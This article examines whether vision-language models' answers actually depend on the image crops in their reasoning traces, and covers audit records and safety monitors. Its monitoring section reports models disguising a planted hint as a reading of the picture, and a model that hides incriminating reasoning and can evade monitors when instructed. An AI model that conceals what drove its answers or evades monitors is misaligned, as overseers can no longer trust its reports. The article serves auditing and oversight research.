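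Some tests need access to the model itself. Visual Evidence Gain requires the model's answer probabilities, and *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the model's attention patterns to estimate how much each image region matters.

A developer without access to the model's output probabilities can make a rougher measurement by sampling. If the model answers 2.5 mg in 19 of 20 runs with the real crop and in 11 of 20 with a random one, the crop's content probably affects the answer, even though 2.5 mg is the most common answer in both cases.

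### What is known about the newest models

Published tests of dependence lag behind the models people use. The most recent closed models in the experiments with black crops and falsified edits were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Yasser and Abrams provide more evidence of utility. They report that the zoom tool raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy on 100 chart questions from 29% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13% to 44%. In their demonstration, Claude had to say which of two nearly touching lines was higher. It was wrong in 36 of 40 attempts without the tool and right in all 40 with it. These gains are so large that the crops' content probably caused them, but confirming this would require a run with substitute crops.

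*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models' single replies with multi-step agent runs on 388 intuitive visual reasoning tasks. In the agent runs, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 41.2% to 57.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. These runs added extra steps and tools at the same time, so the gains can't be attributed to the pictures.

*Sci-MMR* (2026) measures where a model crops and how much of the required evidence it covers in scientific questions. Without tools, MiniMax-M3 covered the most evidence of any model (61.5%) but ranked fifth in accuracy (45.5%), while GPT-5.5 ranked first in accuracy (67.7%). Neither coverage nor accuracy shows what the answer depended on.

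### Audits and accountability

Developers have described these traces quite differently. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, writes that the model zooms in and inspects images step by step, "grounding answers in visual evidence", and cites a quality improvement of 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks. That improvement is evidence that the feature is useful, but not that the model's answers depend on the crops. In the tests with black crops, this dependence varied widely between benchmarks. OpenAI was more cautious when it introduced o3's image reasoning in 2025. It warned of unnecessary image operations and basic perception mistakes, and noted that a model could misread an image even after its tool calls had correctly advanced the reasoning.

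There are strong practical reasons to keep crops in the trace, even if the answer does not depend on them. If a model reads medicine labels from a photograph and gives a carer the wrong dose, a reader can tell from the log whether it cropped the wrong bottle or misread the right one. These faults need different repairs. A person can also check one enlarged label in seconds, much faster than searching the whole photograph.

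A log containing a legible crop of a label and a true description of it can't support a supplier's claim that the model based its answer on that label. To test the claim, an investigator would have to rerun the case with altered crops, which requires the original photograph, the exact returned images, the prompts, the settings and the same version of the model. Even then, the rerun shows how the model tends to behave in such cases and can't prove what happened in the original run.

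Some of these records disappear quickly. OpenAI discards a container's data once the container has gone unused for 20 minutes, so a developer who wants to keep the crops must save them before then. OpenAI also offers developers summaries of its models' reasoning for debugging and auditing, but a summary may leave out the false sentence that an auditor needs to find.

### Safety monitoring

A safety monitor is usually another model that reads traces for signs of trouble. It might need to detect when an answer came from something other than the picture. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with mathematics problems shown entirely in the picture. The only informative text was a planted hint at a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen B. The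 researchers first confirmed that most kinds of hint changed the models' answers, then gave the reasoning to a monitor in two ways.

One version of the monitor was told that there might be a hint and was asked whether it had influenced the reasoning. The other was asked only whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the picture. With models trained to reason at length, the first version often succeeded because the reasoning mentioned the hint. The second struggled because the reasoning included the hint in what looked like a careful reading of the picture. The pattern was reversed with ordinary instruction-tuned models, which mentioned the hint less often but whose shorter reasoning contradicted the picture in ways the second monitor could detect.

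A monitor in real use is more like the second version, since nobody tells it which misleading cue to look for. A stronger monitor may not solve the problem, because GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor on the two models that the researchers tried it with. The experiment involved no crops, and a monitor that could compare each description with its crop would have more evidence. It would catch a false reading of the dosage label, but it would not detect that a true reading had played no part in the answer.

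Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The card's vision section covers only whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that include images.

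OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Replacing crops is one such technique, and it works even when the text is uninformative or misleading. With its users' permission, a provider could rerun a small sample of real requests with altered crops and publish how often the answers changed.
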